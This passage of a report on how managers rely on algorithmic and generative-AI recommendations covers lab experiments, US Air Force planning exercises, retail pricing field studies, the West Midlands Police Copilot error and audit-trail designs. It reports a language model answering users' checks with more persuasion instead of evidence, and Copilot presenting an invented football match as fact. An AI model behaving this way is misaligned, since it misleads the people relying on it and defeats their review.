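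Whether that is worthwhile depends on how serious each mistake is. The dispatcher may not mind occasionally hiring an unnecessary van if it saves her from leaving 225 parcels behind. The experiment found no significant difference between deciding first, waiting and clicking, so writing down her own number first may not be the best approach. According to *Is That Clear?*, people may give lower ratings to designs that make them deliberate, even when those designs reduce over-reliance. A busy dispatcher who disliked the extra step could type any number just to see the recommendation.

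### Learning how earlier advice turned out

Another approach is to tell people whether earlier recommendations were right. Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2021), in *Will We Trust What We Don't Understand?*, compared this with explanations in two experiments, with 800 and 711 participants. Participants predicted how likely speed-dating couples were to want a second date. They made each prediction alone, then revised it after seeing an AI's prediction. Some also saw a bar chart of the factors that influenced the AI's predictions, either in general or for that couple. Some learned after each revision what the couple had decided.

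Ahn and colleagues measured reliance by how far people moved towards the advice:

weight of advice = (initial prediction − final prediction) ÷ (initial prediction − AI prediction)

If the dispatcher first plans for 10 vans, sees a recommendation of 14 and settles on 12, the weight is (10 − 12) ÷ (10 − 14), or 0.5. A weight of zero means she ignored the advice, and one means she adopted it completely.

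Outcome feedback increased the weight participants gave the AI's advice by about 0.3 standard deviations in both experiments. It improved accuracy in the first experiment but not clearly in the second. The charts had smaller effects on weight that were not reliable across the two experiments, and they did not measurably improve accuracy. The AI's advice reduced participants' average error by 14.6 per cent with neither charts nor feedback, and by 18.5 per cent with feedback alone.

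Feedback also led people to give less weight to the AI's next recommendation when following the previous one had made their prediction worse. Their next prediction then tended to be less accurate, because the AI usually predicted better than they did. This analysis was exploratory, but a dispatcher could plausibly ignore a good tool for a week after one bad recommendation.

The participants learned each outcome within moments, and their predictions didn't affect it. Planners rarely get feedback this good. If the system recommends sending a shop 60 patio heaters, and the planner sends 40 and they all sell, she can't tell from the sales figures whether the shop could have sold 60.

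### A management problem without a right answer

Many recommendations to managers are hard to score as right or wrong. MIT Sloan Management Review's *GenAI Tools and Decision-Making* describes an experiment in which MBA students played managers in Amazon's delivery division. Their drivers had been switching off an app that tracked speeding, hard braking and phone use. The drivers considered it invasive and sometimes unfair, and were already under pressure from strict deadlines. The company needed the data for its safety reports.

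Every participant wrote three solutions. One group consulted ChatGPT first, while the other relied on its own reflection and experience. Those who consulted ChatGPT were about twice as likely to propose control measures, such as punishing drivers, installing more cameras or hiring outside auditors. The other group more often suggested listening to the drivers, negotiating with them or reconsidering their workloads.

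The difference remained even when ChatGPT had suggested more humane solutions. The researchers infer that using the tool put people into a detached, analytical frame of mind. This is plausible, but the experiment compared ChatGPT only with thinking alone. A third group that consulted a colleague or a search engine would help show whether the effect is specific to generative AI. The experiment also can't show that the control measures were worse, because nobody tried the solutions on real drivers.

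If the finding holds up, anyone who later reviews such a decision could not tell from a complete record of the advice that asking for it had changed the manager's approach. For example, a manager might install cameras after a long conversation with ChatGPT. Her director could then read the transcript and find that ChatGPT never mentioned cameras and recommended talking to the drivers.

### DASH-2 and the burden of review

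The US Air Force has compared planning software with military staff in a series of exercises called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). In DASH-2, held in 2025, participants had to decide which weapons and aircraft to use against a set of targets. Staff produced three options in about 16 minutes, while software produced ten in about eight seconds, according to a general quoted in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025).

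Some of the software's options would not have worked. The general described the errors as subtle, such as failing to choose the right kind of sensor for the weather. The Air Force's own article, Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, was more enthusiastic and reported that the software's accuracy was "on par with human performance". The two accounts are compatible, since people also make unworkable plans. Henley adds that in one case 70 per cent of the recommendations were valid, and that a single correction would have raised this to more than 90 per cent.

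Two companies each generated more than 6,000 options for about 20 problems in an hour. An officer reviewing 6,000 options in an hour would have 0.6 seconds for each. If she spent a minute on each, the review would take 100 hours. If only 70 per cent of the options were valid, she would have to find 1,800 invalid ones.

She wouldn't need to read them all, because DefenseScoop reported that the software also ranked its options. If she looked only at the top three for each problem, she would have 60 options to review, with a minute for each. But the ranking would determine which options she sees. If the software didn't account for the weather when it generated the options, it might well not account for it when ranking them, and all three could depend on a sensor that doesn't work in cloud. An officer can't review options at 0.6 seconds each, so an organisation has to limit how many she receives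 or decide which ones can go ahead without her review.

### DASH-3 and the 97 per cent

DASH-3 followed later in 2025 and involved operators from the United States, Canada and Britain. Six companies and an Air Force team supplied the software. The tasks included planning an airstrike and protecting a drifting Navy ship. According to Henley in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, people took about 19 minutes to produce options, and 48 per cent of these were viable and tactically valid. The software could produce options in less than a minute, and 97 per cent of the best system's options were viable.

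The Air Force ran the exercise, judged the options and published the figures, and it also wants to develop this kind of software. Its judging may still have been fair, but it would help to know whether the judges could tell which options came from a machine. The figures also compare the best system with the staff as a whole, and a commander choosing a tool in advance would not know which one would score 97 per cent.

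The conditions favoured the software, as the exercise's director explained in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*. The organisers deliberately put the staff under stress and gave them problems outside their usual training. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience with electronic warfare capabilities. Staff and software received the same 20 or so pages of information, but people forgot parts of it under pressure. The company behind the best system had reworked every spreadsheet and translated the written material into a form its software could use. The director said that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that generating options is only one of 13 steps in producing an executable plan.

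It's also unclear how far the result applies to generative AI, so the 97 per cent can't be treated as a score for language models. Henley discusses the risk that language models will produce false information, and quotes the director as saying that his team saw no instances of this. But the article doesn't identify which tools used language models, and conventional software can also match weapons to targets and rank the combinations.

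*A challenging case for Artificial Intelligence*, by Turner, Leggatt and colleagues, describes a British planning aid that used generative AI. Given an issue in planning the 1943 Allied invasion of Sicily, the tool listed the interested parties, described their perspectives and showed the passages it had used. Two former military planners tried it, but both belonged to the research team, and the aim was to guide further development rather than to compare planning with and without the tool.

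Turner and colleagues argue that plans for complex operations are better or worse rather than correct or incorrect, and that people can judge this only in retrospect. This also applies to DASH-3, where an option could be viable, meaning a crew could carry it out, and still be a poor choice. The 97 per cent viability figure also describes what the software proposed, not what officers chose after reading its proposals. One participant said some of the software's options were "about 80% solutions", which increased her trust in it. The missing 20 per cent would be harmless if she reliably identified it, but the viability figures don't measure whether she did.

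The Air Force has continued these exercises in 2026. *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test* (Host, 2026) again reported faster decisions. In the latest DASH exercise, researchers collected data on operators' workload, according to Executive Gov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*. A lighter workload could mean that officers have more time to check plans or that they are checking them less.

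### Short tasks and small stakes

Most participants in the online experiments had little to lose from a wrong answer. Kim and colleagues paid everyone in their final sample $3.75, however many questions they answered correctly, and the typical participant finished in about 15 minutes. *To Trust or to Think* offered a $3 bonus, but only to the best performer in each batch. *Is That Clear?* cites evidence that people rely less on wrong advice when checking it is more worthwhile. The experiments may therefore exaggerate how readily a dispatcher would accept a recommendation of nine vans if she had to apologise to customers when it was wrong.

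But real consequences could also make her more likely to follow bad advice. If she runs out of vans after overriding the system, her director may ask why she thought she knew better, whereas if she had followed it, she could point to the recommendation. None of the online experiments made participants justify their decisions to someone who could penalise them, so they can't show which pressure is stronger.

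The participants also used each tool for only a few minutes, and the tools made enough mistakes that it was useful to doubt them. Theta was wrong half the time, and the AI that examined meals was wrong a quarter of the time. A dispatcher might use a tool every day for a year and find one serious mistake in every 50 plans. Unlike the participants, she would have time to learn its patterns of error, such as estimates that are always too low on Fridays. She could also stop checking after a long run of good plans and miss the next serious mistake.

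## Field studies and surveys of managers who use such systems

Most of the field evidence concerns forecasting and optimisation tools, because managers have used software that recommends prices, orders and stock levels for much longer than they have used generative AI. Researchers can watch experienced staff use these tools for months or years, with real stock and sometimes the manager's own pay at stake. They can measure how often managers override a recommendation and, if the study is well designed, what the overrides cost. But these tools produce numbers without written arguments for them, so the results may not apply to language models.

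### Two algorithms for stocking shops

*Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance* (DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022) describes a field experiment at Tapestry, the company behind Coach and Kate Spade. The participants were allocators, who decide how many units of each product go to each shop. The experiment compared two algorithms that performed about equally well, but only one was easy to understand.

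The interpretable algorithm was a weighted average of sales in the previous three weeks, as Brown explains in *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms*. Suppose a shop sold 20, 30 and then 40 handbags, and the weights are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The algorithm predicts 0.2 × 20 + 0.3 × 30 + 0.5 × 40 = 33 handbags, which an allocator can check on paper. The other algorithm used machine learning to find patterns in 16 weeks of data, including promotions and holidays, instead of following a simple rule. Allocators used each algorithm for half of their decisions.

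When allocators felt very uncertain about demand, they accepted more recommendations from the machine-learning algorithm than from the simple average, and their decisions turned out better. According to Brown, overruling the simple average led to more frequent stockouts, fewer sales and lower revenue.

To find out why, DeStefano and colleagues held 31 interviews with 14 employees: ten decision makers, two managers and two of the algorithms' developers. The researchers call one cause overconfident troubleshooting, in which people reject a recommendation because they think they understand a complex process better than they do. An allocator who sees the figure of 33 might cut the order to 25 because she remembers that a tour group bought a dozen handbags last week. She may be right about the tour group, but understanding how the average works doesn't tell her much about next week's customers.

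The other cause was "social proofing". Allocators couldn't question the machine-learning algorithm in this way, but they were reassured to know that respected colleagues had helped develop and test it.

Besides being harder to interpret, the opaque algorithm used more data and had the backing of colleagues. The researchers attribute its higher acceptance to the combination of peer involvement and an algorithm that allocators couldn't interrogate, so a company that installed an opaque tool without involving its staff might get a different result. It would help to know how acceptance of the simple average changes when colleagues test it too.

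An allocator who overrules the average can tell her director exactly what she thought was wrong with it, while one who accepts the machine-learning figure can say little more than that her colleagues tested it. Contrary to what an organisation might expect, the decisions that came with the fuller explanation did worse in this experiment. Unless the colleagues kept their test results, their approval is weaker support for accepting the figure than the test records London has in mind.

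Both algorithms made predictions rather than generating text, which limits what the experiment can show about language models. The formula for the simple average accurately explained its output, but a language model's written reasons may not accurately explain its answer. Allocators also had to make up their own stories about the average, whereas a language model provides a story with its answer.

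That may be why the laboratory results were the opposite. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, a paragraph of reasons made people more likely to follow an answer, whether it was right or wrong. An experienced allocator can dispute a formula, while a fluent paragraph may persuade a newcomer to agree. The difference could also be due to the participants' experience. An experiment that gave the same allocators a formula on some days and a written explanation on others would help separate the effect of the format from that of experience.

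### Clearance prices at Zara

The fashion retailer Zara holds a clearance sale of about 10 to 12 weeks at the end of each season. One manager per country decides each week which prices to cut. These managers used to cut a price when the stock seemed unlikely to sell out before the sale ended. In 2008, Zara tested software that recommends the prices expected to bring in the most revenue, and clearance revenue rose by 5.8 per cent in the two pilot countries. Managers' bonuses depended on revenue, so Zara expected them to follow the software without being forced to.

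Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023), in *Believing in Analytics*, found that many Zara managers did not follow the software's price recommendations. In the winter 2010 sale, managers in countries where Zara owned the shops kept the recommended price 61.0 per cent of the time, compared with 46.4 per cent in franchise countries, where another firm ran the shops. Managers often cut a price when the software recommended leaving it unchanged.

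Managers' old habit of clearing the shelves seems to explain much of this. Suppose a country has 100 coats left. At €40 each, 70 would sell and bring in €2,800. At €25, all 100 would sell but bring in €2,500. A manager who chooses €25 gives up €300 in revenue but has no coats left over, and unsold coats are easier to see than lost revenue. In countries where Zara owns its stores, each additional week that the stock would take to run out raised the probability of an override by 0.9 percentage points.

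A heavier workload had opposite effects on own-store and franchise managers. Zara's managers set prices for groups of similar products, such as women's basic shirts, and each group contained several price categories. With each extra category, own-store managers became 2.6 percentage points more likely to override the software, while franchise managers became 1.5 points less likely to do so, although the evidence for franchises is weaker. A busy manager, such as the one with 30 rosters to approve, may therefore not always accept what the system proposes, and may instead return to what she did before it was introduced.

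Zara then changed the screen twice. In 2011, it began showing managers their clearance revenue as a percentage of what the initial stock would have earned at full price. If the coats normally cost €50, the full-price value would be €5,000, and revenue of €2,800 would give a score of 56. The 2011 change had no clear effect on how often managers followed the software. In 2012, Zara added each manager's score from the same week of the previous year. Franchise managers then followed the recommendations about 9.5 percentage points more often, relative to own-store managers.

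Zara made each change for everyone at once, so this estimate is valid only if the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. Adherence rose most, by 15.3 points, among franchise managers who had followed the software least, and fell by 4.7 points among those who had followed it most. Some of this could be regression to the mean, which often occurs when researchers group people by an earlier score.

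Neither screen explained why the software recommended leaving a price unchanged. Managers learned how well they were doing only once they had something to compare the number with. This fits fairly well with the speed-dating experiments by Ahn and colleagues, in which learning the outcomes affected reliance more than charts of the algorithm's reasoning did. Showing managers their results may do more to get them to use good recommendations than adding explanations, although a director who asks about one price would still need a reason for it.

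### When overriding the system helps

The Zara study could not measure exactly how much money the overrides lost, because nobody blocked a random selection of them. Zalando, an online fashion retailer, did run experiments that blocked overrides at random. An algorithm sets Zalando's prices by default, and category managers, who each follow one part of the fashion market, can lower them. At the time of the study, their overrides affected about 7 per cent of daily prices and about 15 per cent of revenue.

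Either result was plausible. A category manager may spot a trend before it appears in the sales data. But she sets the same discount in every country, whereas the algorithm can set different prices in Poland and France.

*Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens et al., 2024) describes two experiments at Zalando. In one, which covered 32,000 products in 12 countries, Zalando blocked a random share of the overrides it expected to do badly, which raised profits. The other covered 650,000 products in eight countries, chosen without regard to the expected quality of any override. Blocking all overrides there reduced revenue and had no significant effect on profits, although the overrides that Zalando expected to do well did raise profits.

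Zalando made these predictions by comparing the expected profit margin at the algorithm's price with the margin at the manager's price. It could use the same comparison to allow most overrides and block the worst. Three of the four researchers worked for Zalando, but the random assignment makes these results more convincing than a simple comparison of products with and without overrides.

Averages can hide a weakness in the comparison. If a category manager knows that a style of boot has gone out of fashion but the algorithm's data don't show it yet, the predicted margin at the algorithm's price will be too high. The filter might then block her override just when her knowledge is most useful. She would need a way to appeal to a person.

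Zalando already had pricing managers review the overrides, and they had to approve category managers' proposed discounts for each country. But the pricing managers approved products in batches, sometimes thousands at a time, and checked only that the overall level of discount suited the country. If a director asked why one pair of boots had become cheaper, the pricing manager could confirm having approved the batch but would have had no reason to know about the boots, so the category manager would have to answer.

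In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) found that merchants' overrides of the tool significantly reduced overall profitability at a retailer of car spare parts. However, merchants did better than the tool for products whose sales were still growing, and worse for mature and declining ones. This may be because a new part has too little sales history for the tool to learn from, while a merchant can ask garages what they are starting to repair.

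Managers can also misread sales data in predictable ways. *Discretion in Automated Supermarket Replenishment* examines why supermarket staff order less than an automated system proposes after a product has run out. It attributes this to censorship bias, the mistake of treating recorded sales as total demand when the product sold out. For example, a shop might stock 30 loaves and sell them all by noon when it could have sold 50. The system proposes 45 for the next day, but the manager sees sales of 30 and orders 32, so the shop runs out again by lunchtime.

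For this mistake, a short, specific explanation such as "the shelf was empty from noon" would be useful. A general description of how the forecast works probably wouldn't help, because the manager is wrong about yesterday's sales, not the forecasting method. A company could find out which explanations it needs by looking at where its managers' overrides go wrong.

Managers sometimes do better than an algorithm when they make the whole decision. In *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026) report an experiment at Peru's environmental enforcement agency, where analysts received lists of cases from either their managers or an algorithm. The algorithm's lists reduced the share of cases completed on time by 5 percentage points. The researchers also gave some cases a suggested completion date, which raised the share by about 4 points.

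This is a public agency with a very different goal from a shop's, so the result doesn't contradict the retail studies. No manager corrected the algorithm's list in either group, so the experiment doesn't show whether a combination would have done better than both.

The length of a study also affects what it finds. According to *Examining Behavioral Biases in Discretionary Pricing*, local managers at a pharmacy chain that let them set prices began to do so only after two months. They then tended to raise the prices of drugs that were already expensive. A company that ran a six-week trial would have concluded that its managers had no interest in changing prices, and a 15-minute online experiment could not have detected the delay.

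### What managers do with generative AI

There is much less evidence on generative AI in working organisations, and much of it consists of managers' own accounts. For their master's thesis, *Managerial Use of Generative AI*, Wikner and Bårdén (2025) interviewed nine managers at the engineering consultancy Rejlers. Managers felt more confident using generative AI on subjects they knew well, because they could check its answers, but they also judged those answers more critically. They readily gave it routine tasks but kept for themselves decisions that depended on relationships. They found it less useful for problems specific to the company, because it lacked the background.

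Interviews can show that managers value checking a system's output, but finding out whether the checks are any good requires comparing the checked decisions with their results. At Tapestry, expert allocators checked the output of the simple average, and their corrections cost the company sales. An allocator interviewed about this might well have described her overconfident troubleshooting as careful verification.

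*Generative AI in Knowledge Work* (Yun, Feng and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to observing what people do, though in a role-play rather than at their real jobs. Yun and colleagues asked 16 product managers to imagine that they worked for the software company Notion. The managers had 25 minutes to study 12 interview transcripts and 132 app reviews using a prototype called Yodeai, propose six new features or repairs, and pick the best three. The tool let them combine its output with their own knowledge and verify their work, but Yun and colleagues observed over-reliance. The managers did not have to build the features they chose or explain to customers why a bug had not been fixed.

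Hao, Demir and Eyers (2024), in *Exploring collaborative decision-making*, studied group decisions in three global organisations before and after generative AI was introduced. The study covered four scenarios and involved 14 experts. They report that generative AI reduced mental effort and some biases, especially when people faced an unfamiliar problem and too much information. They also warn of over-reliance and of suggestions that don't suit the context.

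This is weak evidence that the technology caused the improvement. A group that returns to a problem may do better because it has had time to think, and a before-and-after comparison can't easily separate that effect from the tool's. The researchers also found the organisations through their own LinkedIn network and looked for those known for advanced decision-making, which are probably better than most at spotting a poor suggestion.

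Randazzo and colleagues reported in 2025 that when consultants tried to check a language model's answers by questioning it, the model responded with more persuasion. This raises a problem for managers who check answers the same way. If an allocator asks why a shop needs 60 handbags, for example, the model might give three more arguments for 60. She would then have more reasons to accept the figure, but no new evidence that it is right. A simple average avoids this problem because its formula stays the same however often she questions the result.

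This also complicates the laboratory finding that explanations discourage follow-up questions. Whether an unasked question would have helped catch a mistake depends on where the allocator would have looked for the answer. Last month's sales figures or a call to the shop would provide information that doesn't come from the model, whereas another reply from the model may only be a better justification of the same mistake.

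### What surveys of executives can show

Surveys reach many more organisations than field experiments do, but they rely on self-reports. In spring 2025, MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group surveyed executives worldwide about how far their organisations address responsible AI, and received 1,221 responses. They also convened an international panel of academics and practitioners. MIT Sloan Management Review's *AI Explainability* draws on this work to examine whether human oversight can replace explainability, and its subtitle refers to the danger of "rubber-stamping" recommendations.

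The article defines explainability as the ability to give people clear, understandable and meaningful explanations of why a system made a decision. This definition covers explanations of both the plan and the model, so executives at the ski resort and the frozen-food depot could both call their systems explainable and mean quite different things. MIT Sloan Management Review also notes that the European Union's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems and gives individuals a right to explanations, so the law doesn't treat oversight as a replacement for explanation.

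Executives may also answer a question about oversight truthfully without revealing much. At Zalando, an executive could say that a second person approves every discount a category manager proposes, even though that person might have approved discounts on several thousand products at once.

A survey could instead ask for numbers: what share of recommendations managers change, how long they spend on each, and how the changed decisions turn out. An executive could sincerely say that the company's managers trust the system without ever having looked at such figures. Some companies already have the data. Zara recorded both the recommended price and the price its managers chose, which gave Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca more than 374,000 decisions to study.

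## A documented failure: the police report on the Aston Villa v Maccabi Tel Aviv match

On 6 November 2025, the English football club Aston Villa played the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv in Birmingham without visiting fans. A local advisory group had excluded them on the advice of West Midlands Police. When the group's chair later asked for the evidence in writing, the police supplied a report that mentioned an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham United, which never took place. Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, had generated the false reference in response to a search.

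There are two main official accounts of what happened. *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026) is a letter to the Home Secretary giving the preliminary views of Sir Andy Cooke, then the chief inspector of constabulary. It draws on about 200 documents and 20 interviews. *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (Home Affairs Committee, 2026) is a report by MPs that relies partly on confidential evidence, so outsiders can't check all of it.

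Neither account suggests that Copilot recommended the ban or wrote the policing plan. Copilot supplied claims about past events for a risk assessment, so its errors affected the plan by giving it false information, just as an out-of-date salt price would affect the ski resort's order.

### How the police came to recommend a ban

A Safety Advisory Group brings together the council, the police and other bodies to advise on safety at an event. Birmingham City Council was ultimately responsible for the ban, because it issues the event's safety certificate. Within the police, a "gold" commander sets the strategy for an event and a "silver" commander turns it into a plan.

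The police first planned for Maccabi's fans to attend. In early September, they received intelligence of high tension in the area and of a call among some local people to "arm themselves". On 1 October, a West Midlands officer held a video meeting with Dutch commanders who had policed Maccabi's match against Ajax in Amsterdam in November 2024, when there was serious disorder. After that meeting and a review of official Dutch reports, the force came to oppose admitting the fans.

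On 7 October, the silver commander briefed the group orally. Cooke found nothing materially inaccurate in this briefing, although another officer introduced a discrepancy about burned flags. The next day, the gold commander asked the group to review whether away fans should attend. The chair wrote back on 9 October asking for a clearer rationale, and the gold commander replied on 10 October with a letter containing inaccurate statements about Amsterdam. On 16 October, other officers gave a second oral briefing, which did not repeat those statements. The group then advised Aston Villa to give Maccabi's fans no tickets.

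The ban drew heavy criticism, including from the prime minister. Before a further meeting on 24 October, the chair asked for a written report that would support "a wholly fresh consideration of the issue". The silver commander prepared this report, dated 23 October, which contained the false match. The group considered the report eight days after deciding on the ban, which stayed in place.

Cooke listed eight inaccuracies in the report:

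| What the police report claimed | What the inspectors found |
|---|---|
| Maccabi played West Ham in November 2023 | There was no such match |
| The Dutch police deployed 5,000 officers | The Dutch police said 1,200 |
| More than 200 visiting fans had links to the Israeli army | The police had merged several sources and wrongly stated the result as fact |
| 500–600 fans targeted Muslim communities | Some fans targeted individuals, but not residential communities |
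| These fans tore down Palestinian flags | The Dutch police knew of one flag; official reports recorded three incidents involving flags |
| They seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers | An official report mentioned one assault on one driver |
| They threw members of the public into the river | One Maccabi fan went into a canal, apparently thrown by a pro-Palestinian group |
| Several Dutch officers were injured | One officer suffered hearing loss |

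### Whether the AI error affected the ban

The report's false match can't explain the decision of 16 October, because the group had not yet seen the report. The Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC), which investigates possible misconduct by police officers and staff, has nevertheless said that the briefing of 24 October "underpinned" the ban. That fits the dates only if the IOPC meant the group's choice to keep the ban.

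According to the Home Affairs Committee, some of the questionable information in an earlier letter to the group's chair, dated 10 October, also came from an AI search. The letter said, among other things, that people "were thrown into the river" and that the disorder was organised and aimed at Muslim communities. The committee doesn't specify which statements came from AI. Officers left the letter's errors out of their oral briefing on 16 October, but Cooke thought the commanders would still have had them in mind when they decided to recommend a ban.

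However, the force already preferred a ban when it wrote the letter, since the chair had asked it the day before to explain that preference. Neither official account gives a date for the AI searches, so someone may have run one before the force reached its view. But the order of the letters suggests that the AI material mainly supported a view the police already held.

This would fit with Cooke's main finding, which is about people rather than software. He concluded that confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, influenced both the recommendation and how strongly the police presented it. Seven of the eight inaccuracies make the disorder look worse or the fans more dangerous. The exception is the reference to the West Ham match, which, as quoted, doesn't describe anyone's behaviour.

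People were responsible for at least some of the other errors. The chief constable, Craig Guildford, later called the figure of 5,000 officers a "professional assumption". The Dutch police recalled giving that figure, but about a match in Paris. The letter of 10 October had put the Dutch deployment at 2,000, so comparing the force's two papers could have shown that at least one was wrong.

Middle East Eye reported complaints that the inspection had left out Muslim voices. If those complaints are fair, they weaken Cooke's judgement of how well the police weighed the risks in Birmingham. They matter less for his findings about Amsterdam, which he based on Dutch police accounts and official reports.

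The Home Affairs Committee agreed about confirmation bias but also described other pressures. Fans of the Polish club Legia Warsaw had caused serious disorder in Birmingham in 2023, and the police wanted to avoid a repeat. Some councillors who took part in the advisory group had campaigned against the match. The committee found no proof that politics decided the outcome, but could not rule it out. Given these other reasons for the ban, the group would probably have reached the same decision on 16 October without Copilot. The AI material may have mattered more on 24 October, when the group was supposed to reconsider its decision.

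### Three explanations in six weeks

On 1 December, MPs asked Guildford where the West Ham match had come from. He blamed "social media scraping" and denied that it came from an AI search. On 6 January, he told them the force did not use AI and the match had come from a Google search. In a letter dated 12 January, he said it had come from Copilot and apologised. One of Cooke's interviewees had also attributed it to Copilot, calling it "an AI hallucination", the usual term for a false statement that a language model presents as fact.

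The Home Affairs Committee accepted that Guildford, the chief constable, had not intentionally misled it. It had seen evidence that the use of Copilot was unauthorised and that staff did not at first tell him about it. Others in the force knew by 6 January, but nobody had told him before he gave evidence. The committee criticised his "remarkable lack of professional curiosity", since MPs had already asked him about AI five weeks earlier.

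If the force had noted the source beside the sentence about West Ham, he could have answered correctly on 1 December. If it had also kept the query, Copilot's reply and the name of the person who ran the search, investigators could have seen whether Copilot invented the match or the user misread the reply. As with the depot's roster, people could judge the force's conduct without an explanation of the model.

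Records of AI use would not have resolved the dispute about Amsterdam. Nobody recorded the video meeting of 1 October, and the officer who attended turned his handwritten notes into an email and then disposed of them. Cooke could not establish exactly what the Dutch commanders had said. He also found that some material in the written report had not passed through the force's intelligence unit, and that the commander responsible for intelligence had no part in preparing the report.

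The false match was easy to catch even without records. Police forces usually ask colleagues who have dealt with a visiting club's fans, which is why West Midlands Police had approached Dutch police. The supposed 2023 match against West Ham should have made police in London another obvious source of advice, and one phone call to them would have revealed the mistake.

### Who had to answer, and to whom

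In Bovens's terms, the police had several forums to answer to. The advisory group could question their evidence, but the committee found that the group accepted the recommendation on so little evidence that it had to ask for more afterwards. The elected police and crime commissioner, Simon Foster, could dismiss the chief constable. When MPs first wrote to him, he replied that "accountability and liability" lay with the advisory group and that the ban was not a police decision. The committee thought he had put defending the chief constable ahead of holding him to account. Because the group had relied on the police and the commissioner held the group responsible, for a time neither tested the evidence.

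Consequences followed once the inspectorate and Parliament became involved. Cooke's letter came out on 14 January 2026, and the Home Secretary responded by withdrawing her confidence in Guildford, according to the Board of Deputies' *Jewish leaders welcome Home Secretary’s statement that she has no confidence*. Guildford announced his retirement that Friday. The Independent's *Retired chief constable referred to watchdog over Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* reports that Foster said Guildford had acted with honour, but referred him to the watchdog the following Monday.

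The IOPC (2026) had by then opened its own investigation into who prepared the police report, how they obtained the information and what checks were in place. The force also referred a senior officer and a staff member to the IOPC over the use of AI. In February, the committee published a report calling for a culture of transparency and attention to detail in the force.

On 26 August, the IOPC announced that it had notified five people that it was investigating their conduct. A staff member, a senior officer and Guildford face allegations of gross misconduct, and two other senior officers face less serious ones. The staff member allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to help keep it out of briefings. Guildford allegedly failed to ensure proper scrutiny of the report. The notices don't necessarily mean that disciplinary proceedings will follow. But the investigation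 covers senior officers as well as the person who used the tool, whereas it might have covered only that person if they were serving as a moral crumple zone.

A Canadian case from 2024 dealt more directly with whether an organisation is responsible for what its system tells people. Air Canada's website chatbot told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could apply for a bereavement discount after buying his ticket, which contradicted another page on the site. When he sought the money, the airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, rejected this in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* and ordered the airline to pay him about C$650 in damages. The ruling doesn't bind British authorities, and it concerned advice to a customer rather than an internal plan. It also dealt with the airline's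 liability, whereas the IOPC has to decide which individuals, if any, should face disciplinary proceedings.

### One case, and the rules drawn from it

The Birmingham case shows that a false statement from a language model can get past several layers of a large organisation and into a paper meant to support a public decision. We can't tell from it how often this happens, because inspectors and MPs examined the report only after the ban had caused an international row. A similar mistake in the policing plan for a small local event might never have come to light. No comparison group of officers wrote the same report without Copilot, so nobody can measure how much the tool added to the errors that people made themselves.

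Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026) reports that West Midlands Police has barred AI from similar intelligence work. It also reports that the inspectorate's final report, published in September, recommends new national guidance on AI in police intelligence and requires chief constables to put robust checks around AI-assisted risk assessments. The inspectorate's report adds that members of advisory groups should declare any use of AI and that a person should always verify what it generates. Crabb's *Safety Advisory Groups (SAGs) update* (2026) had outlined a new national framework for these groups in May, but its list of significant changes, which included conflicts of interest and training, did not mention AI.

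The rule about declaring AI use would work only if staff admitted to it, and in Birmingham the use was unauthorised and at first undisclosed. Checking the facts doesn't depend on disclosure. An officer who looked up the West Ham match would have found the mistake whether it came from Copilot, Google or a colleague.

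## Designs for recording how a recommendation was made

West Midlands Police gave three explanations in six weeks for one false sentence in a report. Several groups of researchers have designed records that would quickly show how such an error arose, but most have built no more than a prototype.

### What a complete record holds

Suppose the shop chain's planner sends 40 patio heaters to store 14 and the shop sells only 25. Her director wants to know where the 40 came from. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, advise organisations to record a model's inputs and outputs, what its users saw and what happened afterwards. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, add the settings that shape a language model's output and the approvals that people gave. Following their advice, a complete record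 of the heater plan might look like this:

| Item | Heater plan | What the director can check |
|---|---|---|
| Data snapshot | The sales file and stock count as they stood on Monday | Whether the data were current |
| Prompt and hidden instructions | The planner's request, last week's plan and the analyst's standing instructions | Whether something steered the model towards 40 |
| Retrieved documents | The promotions calendar that the tool looked up | Whether it was the right version |
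| Model version and settings | The exact version and the temperature | Whether the supplier had just updated the model |
| Tool calls | The request to the forecasting tool and its reply | Whether the forecast was already wrong |
| Output as displayed | The screen the planner saw, with any warnings | What she could have noticed |
| Edits and reasons | She cut store 22 from 15 to 10 because the warehouse had only 100 heaters | What she checked and changed |
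| Approver | The planner, Tuesday, 9.14 a.m. | Who has to answer |
| Result | 25 sold, 15 left over | How the plan turned out |

The record needs a copy of the sales data as it was when the model used it, because a linked file may change overnight. It also needs a copy of the screen, because the model's full output may include text that the planner never saw. If the model's reasoning included a warning that the sales data looked old, but the tool displayed only the answer, the full output would make the planner look more careless than she was.

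Software can automatically record much of how a recommendation was made. However, a log entry such as "09:14, user 207, plan 5531, approved" shows only that the planner clicked a button, not what she considered. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes automatic recording from measures that need a person to enter what software can't capture, such as the reason for an action. A record of the decision needs both, though the planner's part could be one sentence, such as "I compared the forecast with last May's sales and kept the quantity at 40."

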